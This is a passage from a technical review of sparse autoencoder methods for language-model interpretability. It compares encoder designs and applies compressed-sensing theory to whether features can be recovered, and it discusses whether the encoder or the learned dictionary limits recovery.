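The gate score is positive only when feature 2 is present, so the two scores together always give the right answer. An encoder with one direction can't both detect feature 2 and measure it correctly. If it uses (0, 1), any threshold low enough to keep feature 2, which scores 1.0, also lets in feature 3, which scores 1.6. If it uses (−4/3, 1), it detects feature 2 correctly but gives 0.2 instead of 1.0 when feature 1 is also present.

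In general, if a latent with one direction is on for some activation, it must also be on, with a larger magnitude, for every activation with a higher score. It therefore can't represent evidence that makes a feature more likely to be present but weaker when present. The TopK cutoff varies between tokens, but within each token TopK still selects the latents with the highest scores.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs with fully separate weights on a one-layer language model, and these performed slightly worse than the tied version. This suggests that tying the weights does little harm in practice, but the test was narrow. Their loss also trains the gate scores to reconstruct the activation. A gate like (−4/3, 1) would do this badly, because its score of 0.2 is a poor estimate of a magnitude of 1.0. The loss may therefore have discouraged separate weights from specialising in detection.

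### The comparisons of 2024

On Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, gated SAEs often needed half as many active latents as L1-trained SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions equally well. The L1-trained SAEs had 50% more latents in total, to equalise training compute. On the one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, the bias measure was close to 1 for gated SAEs.

Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of that gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1-trained SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage, but the model still performed much worse than the gated SAE. Most of the improvement therefore came from better directions. The L1 penalty had distorted the directions as well as the magnitudes, and rescaling the magnitudes afterward cannot correct the directions.

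Rajamanoharan and colleagues later compared JumpReLU SAEs with gated and TopK SAEs, using 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK. Five people rated 405 latents and found no large differences in interpretability between the three types. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, but these were always less than 0.06% of the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement.

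BatchTopK outperformed TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues also found that it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on Gemma at every sparsity level, but it disturbed the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the lowest setting, with 16 active latents. BatchTopK's practical advantage is that users can set the average L0 directly, though they still have to work out which value is right.

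### Refitting the magnitudes with the support frozen

An encoder may reconstruct activations better because its directions have improved, even if it still shrinks magnitudes. To test the magnitudes separately, Gao and colleagues froze the dictionary and the set of latents the encoder had turned on for each activation, then searched for the nonnegative magnitudes that gave the lowest reconstruction error. If a penalty had pushed the magnitudes down, refitting should raise them.

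It did so for ReLU SAEs on language-model activations but not for TopK SAEs. Refitting improved the reconstructions of both but closed only part of the gap between them, which agrees with the rescaling experiment on gated SAEs.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test in July 2026 on a small synthetic model, using 5,000 activations that the SAEs had not seen:

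| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Average active latents | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Reduction in reconstruction error from refitting | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in active magnitudes | +22.5% | −0.05% |

The 22.5% rise is direct evidence of shrinkage. TopK's magnitudes show no systematic shift, but they weren't accurate either, since refitting removed almost two thirds of its error. Some magnitudes must have been too high and others too low. A one-pass encoder makes these errors when atoms overlap, because each score includes interference from the other features. An average change near zero rules out a uniform downward bias, but it could hide an upward bias in some latents, which thresholding can also cause.

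Before refitting, the average errors over three training runs were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the refitted models started near those averages, refitting reduced their errors to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, respectively. The L1 model's supports would then have been better for reconstruction than TopK's, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found in language models. Surprisingly, the L1 dictionary was still worse, matching 77% of the true features that the model represented, while TopK matched all of them.

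The experiment's small scale limits what it can show about language models. Bal's model compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them. The SAEs had 128 atoms. Each feature was present 5% of the time, so an activation contained about 1.1 represented features on average, but both SAEs used about four latents per activation. Many of the refitted magnitudes therefore can't belong to distinct features that were present.

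The test also takes the support as given. Suppose features 2 and 3 are both present with magnitude 1, but the encoder selects only latent 2. The best refit gives latent 2 a magnitude of 1.8, because latent 2 absorbs the part of feature 3 that points along d₂. Refitted magnitudes minimize reconstruction error for the selected support, but they equal the true magnitudes only if the support and the atoms are right.

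### Keeping L1 but changing its weight

The spike-and-slab lasso avoids most shrinkage by penalising large coefficients less. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) apply a related idea to SAEs in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They give each latent its own L1 weight, which falls within set limits as the latent's running average activity rises.

A latent's average activation over all tokens combines how often it is on with how large it is when on. Suppose one latent is on for 1 in 10 tokens with magnitude 1, and another is on for 1 in 1,000 tokens with magnitude 10. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.01. If a latent's penalty weight is inversely proportional to its average, the second latent gets ten times the weight of the first, even though its magnitude is ten times larger when it is on. The spike-and-slab lasso avoids this problem because its penalty depends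 on the coefficient's value in each individual case.

The method also adds an L2 penalty, with weight λ₂, to make the codes more stable when atoms overlap. With one atom, this penalty divides every magnitude by 1 + 2λ₂, so some shrinkage returns. On synthetic data with unrelated atoms, Chaudhry and colleagues report that the penalty slightly reduced explained variance, but more atoms stayed in use than with TopK, which they trained without its usual auxiliary loss.

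### Signed latents and curved activations

All the encoders so far allow only positive codes, so a direction and its opposite need two latents. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the k scores with the largest absolute values, and show a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative codes, but in the gated design. A latent is zero when its gate score is between two thresholds, and positive or negative otherwise. The encoder uses the thresholds to determine presence and doesn't subtract them from the magnitude.

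In tests on two language models with 64 latents active, this SAE explained about as much variance with 16,384 latents as an ordinary gated SAE did with 32,768. Its share of latents that were never active was lower by 0.35 to 0.82. But when Wieciech and colleagues had the latents judged blind, the two signs of a latent rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites. A signed latent may often hold two unrelated features that switch on separately. In that case, knowing that the latent is nonzero isn't enough to tell which feature is present, and each sign has to be interpreted separately. The magnitude and the gate still use the same direction, so the limitation derived above remains.

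In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replace the curve that converts a score into a magnitude with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all latents. They set negative outputs to zero, so a latent is on when its output is positive, and that output is its magnitude. They start from a trained ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK SAE, add 20 parameters and continue training at the same L0. Reconstruction improved for all three types on three language models. For SAEs that started with a ReLU, most of the gain came from the trainable curve.

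A curve can help because the score is not always the best guess. In the spike-and-slab example with a presence rate of 1%, observations of 3, 4 and 5 had posterior means of 0.42, 2.92 and 4.48. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, so training for reconstruction should favour a curve that stays low for doubtful scores and approaches a straight line for strong ones. This is also shrinkage, but it reflects doubt about presence, and removing it would make reconstruction worse. However, the 2.92 is a magnitude of 3.6 multiplied by an 81% chance that the feature is present, so it understates the magnitude when the feature is known to be present.

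## Checking whether the active features can be recovered when the dictionary is known

An encoder can miss a feature because the encoder is poor, or because the activation doesn't contain enough information for any method to find the feature. Compressed sensing helps to separate these cases. Its theorems assume the dictionary is known and show when the equation x = Dz has only one sparse solution, and when a practical method will find it. Below, the dictionary has n atoms of length 1 in d dimensions, and k features are present.

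### Spark: when only one sparse code fits

Suppose two different codes, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the dictionary maps it to zero, so some group of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent group of atoms. If the spark is above 2k, no two different codes with at most k nonzero entries give the same activation.

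Any two of the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) are linearly independent, but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. A code with one feature is therefore unique, but a code with two may not be. In the earlier examples, (0, 0, 2) was the only code with a single nonzero entry for its activation, while (1, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0, 1.25) gave the same activation.

The spark can't exceed d + 1, since any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. A random dictionary reaches this maximum, so with a random dictionary in 2,304 dimensions, the width of the language model Gemma 2 2B, every code with up to 1,152 features would be unique. But uniqueness doesn't provide a way to find the code, except by trying one support after another. Computing the spark is also NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, so no known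 method is fast for every dictionary.

The spark condition also does not account for noise. Under this condition, a feature with magnitude 0.01 is as easy to recover as one with magnitude 10, and two atoms with a cosine of 0.999 do not prevent recovery, because they are not parallel.

### Coherence: a bound that is easy to compute

The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. It gives a lower bound on the spark. Take any s atoms and write down their inner products as a square table, with ones on the diagonal and entries of at most μ elsewhere. If (s − 1)μ is below 1, each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row combined, which makes the atoms independent. A dependent group must therefore have at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, and the spark is above 2k whenever

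k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Besides uniqueness, this condition guarantees that minimising the sum of absolute values finds the true code when there is no noise. Orthogonal matching pursuit also finds it under the same conditions. This greedy method repeatedly adds the atom closest to the unexplained remainder and refits all the magnitudes.

Wang and colleagues give a looser condition for uniqueness, μ(k − 1) < 1, but the three atoms are a counterexample. The atoms have a coherence of 0.8, so they meet this condition at k = 2, yet two different codes fit the same activation.

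Coherence can't be arbitrarily low when there are more atoms than dimensions. The Welch bound, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, is

μ ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, a common size for an SAE, this gives μ ≥ √(14,080 / (2,304 × 16,383)) = 0.0193. Then 1/μ is at most 51.8, and (1 + 51.8)/2 = 26.4, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active features, even with the best possible dictionary. The limit is much lower for a random dictionary, because coherence depends only on the worst of the 134 million pairs of atoms. The largest cosine would be about 0.12, and the guarantee would cover at most 4 active features.

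One pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.8 lowers the limit to a single feature for the whole dictionary, including inputs that have nothing to do with that pair. A finer calculation avoids some of this pessimism by adding up each atom's actual overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did this for a one-pass ReLU encoder that uses the atoms themselves as its weights. They assume that every present feature has magnitude 1. The encoder can find the right support for every set of up to k features exactly when, for each atom,

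(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in absolute value) < 1

Positive overlaps raise the score of an absent feature, and negative overlaps lower the score of a present feature. If one pair has a cosine of 0.8 and all other overlaps are ±0.02, the condition holds up to k = 5 instead of k = 1.

A dictionary that reaches the Welch bound again gives 26. If such a dictionary of 16,384 atoms exists, the one-pass encoder works for every set of 26 features and fails for at least one set of 27. The coherence bound is then the exact limit for this encoder, although a search might still succeed with more than 26 features.

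### Restricted isometry: from the square root of d to nearly d

The coherence guarantee grows only with the square root of d, so doubling the number of active features takes about four times as many dimensions. A different condition, the restricted isometry property, can hold with far fewer. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most 2k nonzero entries. The dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every such code. If δ is below 1, no such code except zero can vanish, so codes with k features are unique. If δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, L1 minimisation also tolerates noise. Its error is then at most a constant times the size of the noise, a result from 2008 that Vompa (2026) cites in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*.

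A random dictionary has this property with high probability when d is at least a constant times k log(n/k), the estimate given earlier for superposition. The same dictionary then works for every set of k features.

Elhage and colleagues qualify this estimate. If each feature is present with a fixed probability, adding features also raises the number present at a time. Suppose each feature appears on one token in 10,000. With a million features, about 100 are present at a time and k log(n/k) is about 920. With two million, about 200 are present and k log(n/k) doubles to about 1,840. The number of features then grows only in proportion to d. Exponential growth requires k to stay fixed, so each feature must become rarer as the dictionary grows.

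Similar atoms easily break the restricted isometry property. If two atoms have cosine c, the code that is 1 on the first and −1 on the second has squared length 2, but the activation it produces has squared length 2 − 2c. So δ is at least c, and any pair with a cosine above 0.414 rules out the L1 guarantee even for k = 1. The count for random dictionaries doesn't automatically apply to learned ones, which are not random. A weaker version of the property, which covers only combinations that occur in the data, is more relevant when the dictionary has to be learned too.

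The guarantee is also limited for weak features. It bounds the error of the whole code, so the recovered code could miss a feature whose magnitude is below the bound and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Why typical inputs can exceed the guarantee

The coherence bound of 26 has to hold for the worst possible set of features, in which all the interference adds up. Most sets are much easier to recover. If every overlap in a dictionary is +0.0193 or −0.0193, and 50 features are present with magnitude 1, the score of an absent feature is a sum of 50 terms, each +0.0193 or −0.0193. If all the terms are positive, the score is 0.97, almost the same as that of a present feature. If the signs are random, the typical size of the score is √50 × 0.0193, or 0.14. The highest score among the 16,334 absent features would then be about 0.5, and the lowest among the present ones about 0.7. A cutoff of 0.6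 would therefore give the right support, with nearly twice as many features as the worst-case bound allows.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when features appear independently at random, the one-pass encoder can handle on the order of d/log n active features, compared with √d in the worst case. However, the constants in the theorem are conservative. For a best-case dictionary of this size and a 1% risk of error, it covers an average of only about 12 active features, fewer than the worst-case bound of 26, so the advantage it proves appears only in larger problems.

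Sharper results exist for random dictionaries. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, located the point at which the lasso starts to find the right support in noise:

d = 2k log(n − k) + k + 1

As the problem grows, the probability of success approaches 1 if d is above this value by at least a fixed percentage, and 0 if d is below it by at least a fixed percentage. With 16,384 atoms and 2,304 dimensions, the limit is about 113 active features, provided their magnitudes are large enough.

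These counts rely on interference being as likely to cancel as to add up. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as examples of features that occur together and may have similar directions. For groups of such features, the worst case may be more accurate than the typical one.

### Finding the support in noise: the irrepresentable condition

Recovering a code exactly without noise is a different task from finding its support in noise, and a method can succeed at only one of them. Suppose three features with orthogonal atoms are present, each with magnitude 1. A fourth feature is absent, and its atom has an inner product of 0.4 with each of the other three. The four atoms are linearly independent, so only one code fits the activation exactly, and any method that requires an exact fit finds it.

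The lasso doesn't fit the activation exactly, because it trades accuracy against the L1 penalty. If the code contains only the true features, the penalty shrinks each by λ and leaves a remainder of λ(d₁ + d₂ + d₃). (The basic SAE shrinks them by λ/2, because it doesn't halve the squared error as the lasso does.) The inner product of this remainder with the fourth atom is 0.4λ + 0.4λ + 0.4λ = 1.2λ. This is greater than the penalty of λ per unit of magnitude, so turning on the absent feature lowers the lasso's loss. With λ = 0.2, the true features get a magnitude of 0.77 and the false one 0.08. A smaller λ makes the false magnitude smaller but never zero. Making the true features stronger doesn't help either, because the remainder doesn't depend on their magnitudes.

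Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call the general rule the irrepresentable condition. Let D_S contain the atoms of the present features. For every absent feature j, the condition is

|dⱼᵀ D_S (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ sign(z_S)| < 1

where sign(z_S) lists the signs of the present coefficients. When the present atoms are orthogonal and all coefficients are positive, the left side is just the size of the sum of dⱼ's inner products with them, which is 1.2 in the example. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right support as the amount of data grows. Sufficiency requires the left side to stay below 1 by a fixed margin. If the condition fails, no amount of data and no choice of λ fixes the problem.

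In their setting, more data means more observations in a regression. Here it would mean more dimensions per activation, and the number of dimensions in a given layer is fixed. But in the example, the error occurs even without noise.

The condition predicts the effect of similar atoms in more detail than coherence does. If only one feature is present, an absent atom that has a cosine of 0.8 with it causes no error, since 0.8 is below 1. When (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both present, the inner products of the atom (0.6, 0.8) with them sum to 1.4, which explains the false report of feature 3 in the first section. Many small overlaps can also cause an error. With 100 orthogonal atoms present, an average inner product just above 0.01 is enough if all the inner products have the same sign.

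Overlap among the present atoms can help. If the three present atoms in the example also had inner products of 0.4 with one another, the left side would be 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and the lasso would leave the fourth feature out. The penalty then shrinks each magnitude less, as in the earlier shrinkage example, which leaves less for the absent feature to explain. Negative overlaps matter less for an SAE than for the ordinary lasso because the SAE's code can't be negative, so only a sum above +1 causes an error.

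The harm this does depends on what the code is for. In the example, a cutoff of 0.3 would remove the false feature and keep all three true ones. But someone who counts every nonzero latent as present would report a false feature for every input of this kind.

### How strong a feature must be

Even with a perfect dictionary, a feature can be too weak to distinguish from the noise. When the atoms are orthogonal, a standard cutoff for excluding nearly all absent features is √(2 log n) noise standard deviations, the same as the lasso's λ in the earlier example. For n = 16,384 candidates, this is √(2 × 9.70), or about 4.4.

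At this cutoff, the chance that at least one absent feature exceeds it is about 9%. A present feature with a magnitude of 4.4 exceeds the cutoff half the time, and one with a magnitude of about 6.4 does so 98% of the time. If 50 features are present and the method has to find all of them, the required magnitude is roughly √(2 log n) + √(2 log 50), or 7.2.

These requirements are strict because the whole support must be recovered exactly. In the earlier spike-and-slab example, presence became more likely than absence at 3.57 noise standard deviations. With 16,384 candidates, that cutoff would admit about three absent features per activation. This may be acceptable for estimating how often a feature occurs, but not for listing exactly which features are active on one token. Dictionary size has little effect on the cutoff for exact recovery, which rises only from 4.4 to 5.3 noise standard deviations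 when the number of candidates grows from 16,384 to a million.

Zhao and Yu's conditions for the lasso include a minimum magnitude, as do Wainwright's. Wainwright requires the smallest magnitude to be larger than the noise in the estimates plus the shrinkage from the penalty, both of which can grow when present atoms overlap.

A feature therefore needs a larger magnitude to be identified when its atom is similar to another. Suppose feature 2 is present with magnitude m, and the cosine between its atom and the atom of absent feature 3 is c. The closest approximation using feature 3 alone has magnitude cm and differs from the activation by m√(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.8, the difference is 0.6m, so the magnitude must be 7.3 noise standard deviations for the difference to reach 4.4. With a cosine of 0.99, the magnitude must be 31. Spark is the same in all three situations because the atoms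 are linearly independent in each.

### Linear and nonlinear recovery

A sparse search can compare explanations, but a linear decoder takes one fixed inner product per feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that this is a real handicap. They distinguish linear representation, which the working model assumes, from linear accessibility, in which a fixed inner product also reads each feature back. When every set of k features has to work, nonlinear recovery takes on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. Linear recovery takes at least on the order of

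(k²/log k) × log(n/k)

and k² log n is enough.

Let bᵢ be the vector that reads feature i. Feature j disturbs this reading by bᵢ · dⱼ, and the proof considers the matrix of these products. If 2k features each disturb the reading by more than ε/k, then at least k of them do so in the same direction, and the error exceeds ε when those k are present. So nearly all the off-diagonal entries must be small. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries of about ε/k elsewhere must have a rank that grows almost as fast as k². This matrix has rank at most d, so d must grow at least that fast.

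Garg and colleagues also prove that this lower bound still holds with an added offset and an increasing activation function, so it applies to ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. It doesn't cover TopK, whose cutoff changes with the input, but TopK's scores contain the same interference.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so a typical model width of 4,096 would be far too small for linear recovery but plenty for nonlinear recovery.

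Both figures set an unspecified constant to 1 and concern the worst set of features, so they are only rough guides. For typical sets in a random dictionary, more precise formulas are available. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive one for a single layer of thresholds that reads features of magnitude 1:

d = k[√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k))]²

They compare it with Wainwright's formula for the lasso and with 2k log(n/k), a 2009 result for L1 minimisation without noise. For 100 active features out of a million, these give:

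| Method | Sets of features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recovery, constant set to 1 | every set | 920 |
| L1 minimisation without noise | typical sets | 1,840 |
| Lasso with noise | typical sets | 2,860 |
| One layer of thresholds | typical sets | 6,900 |
| Linear recovery, constant set to 1 | every set | 20,000 |

For typical inputs, the gap between a threshold layer and the L1 methods is a factor of two to four, not twenty. Vompa likewise shows that for a support fixed in advance, the number of dimensions needed for linear recovery is proportional to k, not k². Most of the difference between 920 and 20,000 therefore comes from requiring linear recovery to work for every possible combination.

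Still, a model with 4,096 dimensions would have enough for the lasso but too few for the threshold layer. Li and colleagues' finite-size correction lowers the 6,900 to about 5,000, which is still more than 4,096. The formulas assume a random dictionary, so the comparison with a real model is only suggestive.

Features with similar atoms can still be recovered linearly, because the reading vector doesn't have to point along the atom. The vector (−4/3, 1), used earlier as a gate, has a dot product of 1 with the atom (0, 1) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8), so it reads feature 2 perfectly when only features 2 and 3 can occur. But it also multiplies the noise by its length, 1.67. Garg and colleagues show more generally that different features can have nearly parallel atoms and still be linearly accessible, but not if all atoms and reading vectors have lengths close to 1.

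Weak features are a more serious problem for a linear decoder, even without noise. If all present features have magnitude 1, a cutoff can separate them from absent features when every error is below 0.5. If the weakest present feature has magnitude 0.1, the errors must be below 0.05. In Vompa's bound, the number of dimensions grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many dimensions. Exact L1 recovery without noise doesn't need these extra dimensions, because it fits the strong and weak features together instead of treating the strong ones as interference.

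## Finding out whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

The guarantees for L1 minimisation apply to a search that runs separately for each activation. An SAE replaces that search with one linear map and a threshold, and the accuracy it loses is called the amortisation gap. An SAE also has to learn its dictionary, so a wrong code can come from the encoder, the dictionary or both. A better encoder can be added to a trained SAE, but a bad dictionary has to be learned again, so it matters which is at fault.

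### Searching for a code in steps

The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises the lasso objective, ½‖x − Dz‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|, with the dictionary fixed. For codes that can't be negative, it starts from all zeros and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the remainder r = x − Dz, the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained.
2. Add η(dᵢ · r) to each coefficient, where η is a step size.
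3. Subtract ηλ from each coefficient and set negative results to zero.

Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) again, with only feature 3 present at magnitude 2, so that x = (1.2, 1.6). With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the code changes like this:

| Steps | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |

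The first step rebuilds x to within about 0.12, but with all three features on. The later steps hardly change the reconstruction. They move strength from features 1 and 2 to feature 3, which reconstructs the same activation with a smaller sum of coefficients. It takes 96 steps to turn off both absent features.

FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, applies the same steps to a point slightly beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last change. After t steps, the upper bound on its error in the objective shrinks as 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA.

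A one-pass encoder amounts to ISTA's first step, so it leaves out every later correction based on the remainder. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, write the score of atom i, without noise, as

dᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)zⱼ, summing over j ≠ i

The sum is interference from the other features. ISTA estimates it from the current code and subtracts it, while a one-pass encoder can only handle it with fixed weights and offsets. One compromise, learned ISTA (LISTA), runs a fixed number of steps with trained weights. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it matches FISTA in 10 to 20 steps instead of more than 100.

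### Why one pass can't recover every code

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap is never zero in the case that matters for superposition. If there are n features in d dimensions, with k log(n/k) ≤ d < n, and up to k ≥ 2 features can be present together, then no encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU recovers every possible code.

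To prove this for positive magnitudes, let Aᵢⱼ be the score that feature j, alone and at magnitude 1, gives latent i. Latent i must output the magnitude of feature i at every strength, so Aᵢᵢ = 1 and the offset is zero. Its output must also stay the same when another feature j is present, and since scores add, Aᵢⱼ must be zero. A is therefore the identity matrix, which has rank n. But A is also the encoder's weights multiplied by the dictionary, and that product passes through d dimensions, so its rank is at most d. This is a contradiction because d < n. The argument also works for a JumpReLU, because its output equals the score whenever it is on.

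The theorem's standard is exact recovery of every code, so an encoder falls short if it gets a single code wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are or how often they occur. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier, more favourable proofs, including one by Rangamani and colleagues from 2018. Those proofs assume that the codes come from a suitable random distribution and that the encoder's weights start near the true dictionary. Under these assumptions, a one-pass encoder can find the right support with high probability. The earlier results for typical sets of features in a random dictionary agree with this.

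Vafaii and colleagues prove a related limit for presence alone, in a noisy model where each feature is either 0 or 1. If atom i overlaps with another atom j without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of x gives the exact inclusion probability of feature i for every x. This holds even with fewer features than dimensions. When x makes it clear whether feature j is present, only the evidence along atom i matters for feature i. When feature j is in doubt, evidence for it also counts against feature i, and one fixed set of weights can't be right in both cases. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, tied gated and fixed-threshold BatchTopK encoders, but not TopK.

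### How large the gap is in small experiments

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features present at a time. Their score matches each true feature to one latent and averages the correlations between their values, so 1 means perfect recovery apart from order and scale. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and optimising the code for each input scored highest. The best score was only about 0.75, perhaps because 8 dimensions are too few. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that L1 recovery starts to work at about 2k log(n/k) dimensions, which is 10 here.

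When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding and the encoder with a hidden layer both learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's. So a weak encoder can worsen the atoms as well as the codes.

On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues asked a language model to explain 500 latents from each method, then use the explanations to predict when the latents would be active. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and iterative sparse coding. This is good evidence that a more complex encoder doesn't have to make latents harder to interpret. It doesn't support iterative search, although O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's lower score to poor tuning.

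### Withholding combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed a harder test, in which familiar features appear in unfamiliar combinations. They generated between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 present at a time and magnitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and projected them through a random matrix without noise. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. The task was to tell whether feature 1 was above 0.5. An encoder that had learned to rely on the features that accompanied feature 1 in training would fail.

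FISTA with the true dictionary still performed well. Its codes had a correlation with the true codes of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on withheld ones, and a classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the codes. SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5, regardless of the number of dimensions.

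More training data didn't improve the SAEs either. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 activations, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1. Classical dictionary learning, using FISTA for its search, rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with 1,000 activations.

A more flexible encoder didn't solve the problem. In a toy version with three features in two dimensions, an extra layer made recovery nearly perfect on the training combinations, but the encoder assigned every activation from the withheld combination to one of those it had been trained on. Reducing the amortisation gap on training data can therefore leave a large gap on other data.

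### Swapping the encoder

To find the source of the failure, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs the codes barely improved, whereas they should have improved a lot if the encoder was at fault. The original encoder and FISTA both scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, while classical dictionary learning scored 0.75 to 0.95 with its own dictionary. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of from zeros made no difference after 100 steps.

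The penalty matters in such a comparison. FISTA used λ = 0.1, a thousand times the weight in SAE training, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried values from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features, the best results for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were roughly these:

| | One-pass encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's dictionary | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| True dictionary | not tested | 0.95 |

The learned atoms were wrong. At this size, the average cosine between a learned atom and its matching true atom was only 0.2 to 0.35. The supports were also mostly wrong. A TopK SAE turned on about 10 latents, which was the right number, but only 3% of them matched features that were present. A ReLU SAE turned on about 120, of which 0.9% were correct. Refitting the magnitudes on these supports made the codes worse.

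The table supports a weaker conclusion than Barin-Pacela and colleagues' claim that the dictionary is the bottleneck. Better inference alone gained 0.15, and better inference with the true dictionary gained 0.70. The table has no entry for a one-pass encoder with the true dictionary, so there is no way to divide the remaining 0.55 between the dictionary alone and its combination with better inference. If that encoder scored only 0.4, for example, neither change would achieve much alone.

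TopK with 100 features is an exception, as it seems to have learned good atoms and the fault seems to lie with its encoder. Its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached about 0.87 on withheld combinations. Its own encoder had levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data.

The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries may also have been unusually poor because the penalty in training was weak. Except on the largest problems, these SAEs turned on about 90% of their latents, although only 10 features were present. When the code is that dense, training does little to move the atoms toward the true ones, and raising λ after training can't fix them. TopK, which had the right sparsity built in, learned much better atoms.

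### Classical dictionary learning also fails at scale

With 10,000 features, classical dictionary learning fell to a correlation of about 0.3. It still did about equally well on familiar and withheld combinations, which suggests that the fault lay in its dictionary rather than its inference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as a sign that scalable dictionary learning is the main open problem.

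A shortage of data could also explain much of the failure. The scaling experiments used 5,000 training activations with 10 features present in each, so each feature appeared about 10 times when there were 5,000 features and about 5 times when there were 10,000. In the experiment with 100 features, the score was about 0.5 when each feature appeared 10 times and 0.98 when each appeared 100 times. Language-model SAEs train on millions or billions of tokens, so the failure at 10,000 features doesn't show that the method would fail on a language model.

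### What the language-model results can show

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and tested the codes on eight text-classification tasks. A simple classifier had a mean accuracy of 95.79% on the codes from classical dictionary learning, 94.63% on a TopK SAE's codes and 95.62% on the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, the mean accuracy was 92.38% on the classical codes and 92.21% on both the TopK codes and the raw activations.

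On Gemma, the SAE lost to classical dictionary learning on all eight tasks. The two methods differ in both dictionary and inference, so these scores don't show whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary is at fault. They also don't show that either dictionary is right, because the raw activations did almost as well without one. The tasks didn't hold out any known combinations of features, so they didn't test for the failure found in the synthetic data. The results do show that FISTA is practical with 16,384 atoms.

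### Two diagnoses

O'Neill and colleagues blame the encoder, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary. The two findings are compatible because the experiments held different things fixed. Better inference helps when the dictionary is the true one, but it helps little when the dictionary is bad, because inference can't find a feature whose atom is missing.

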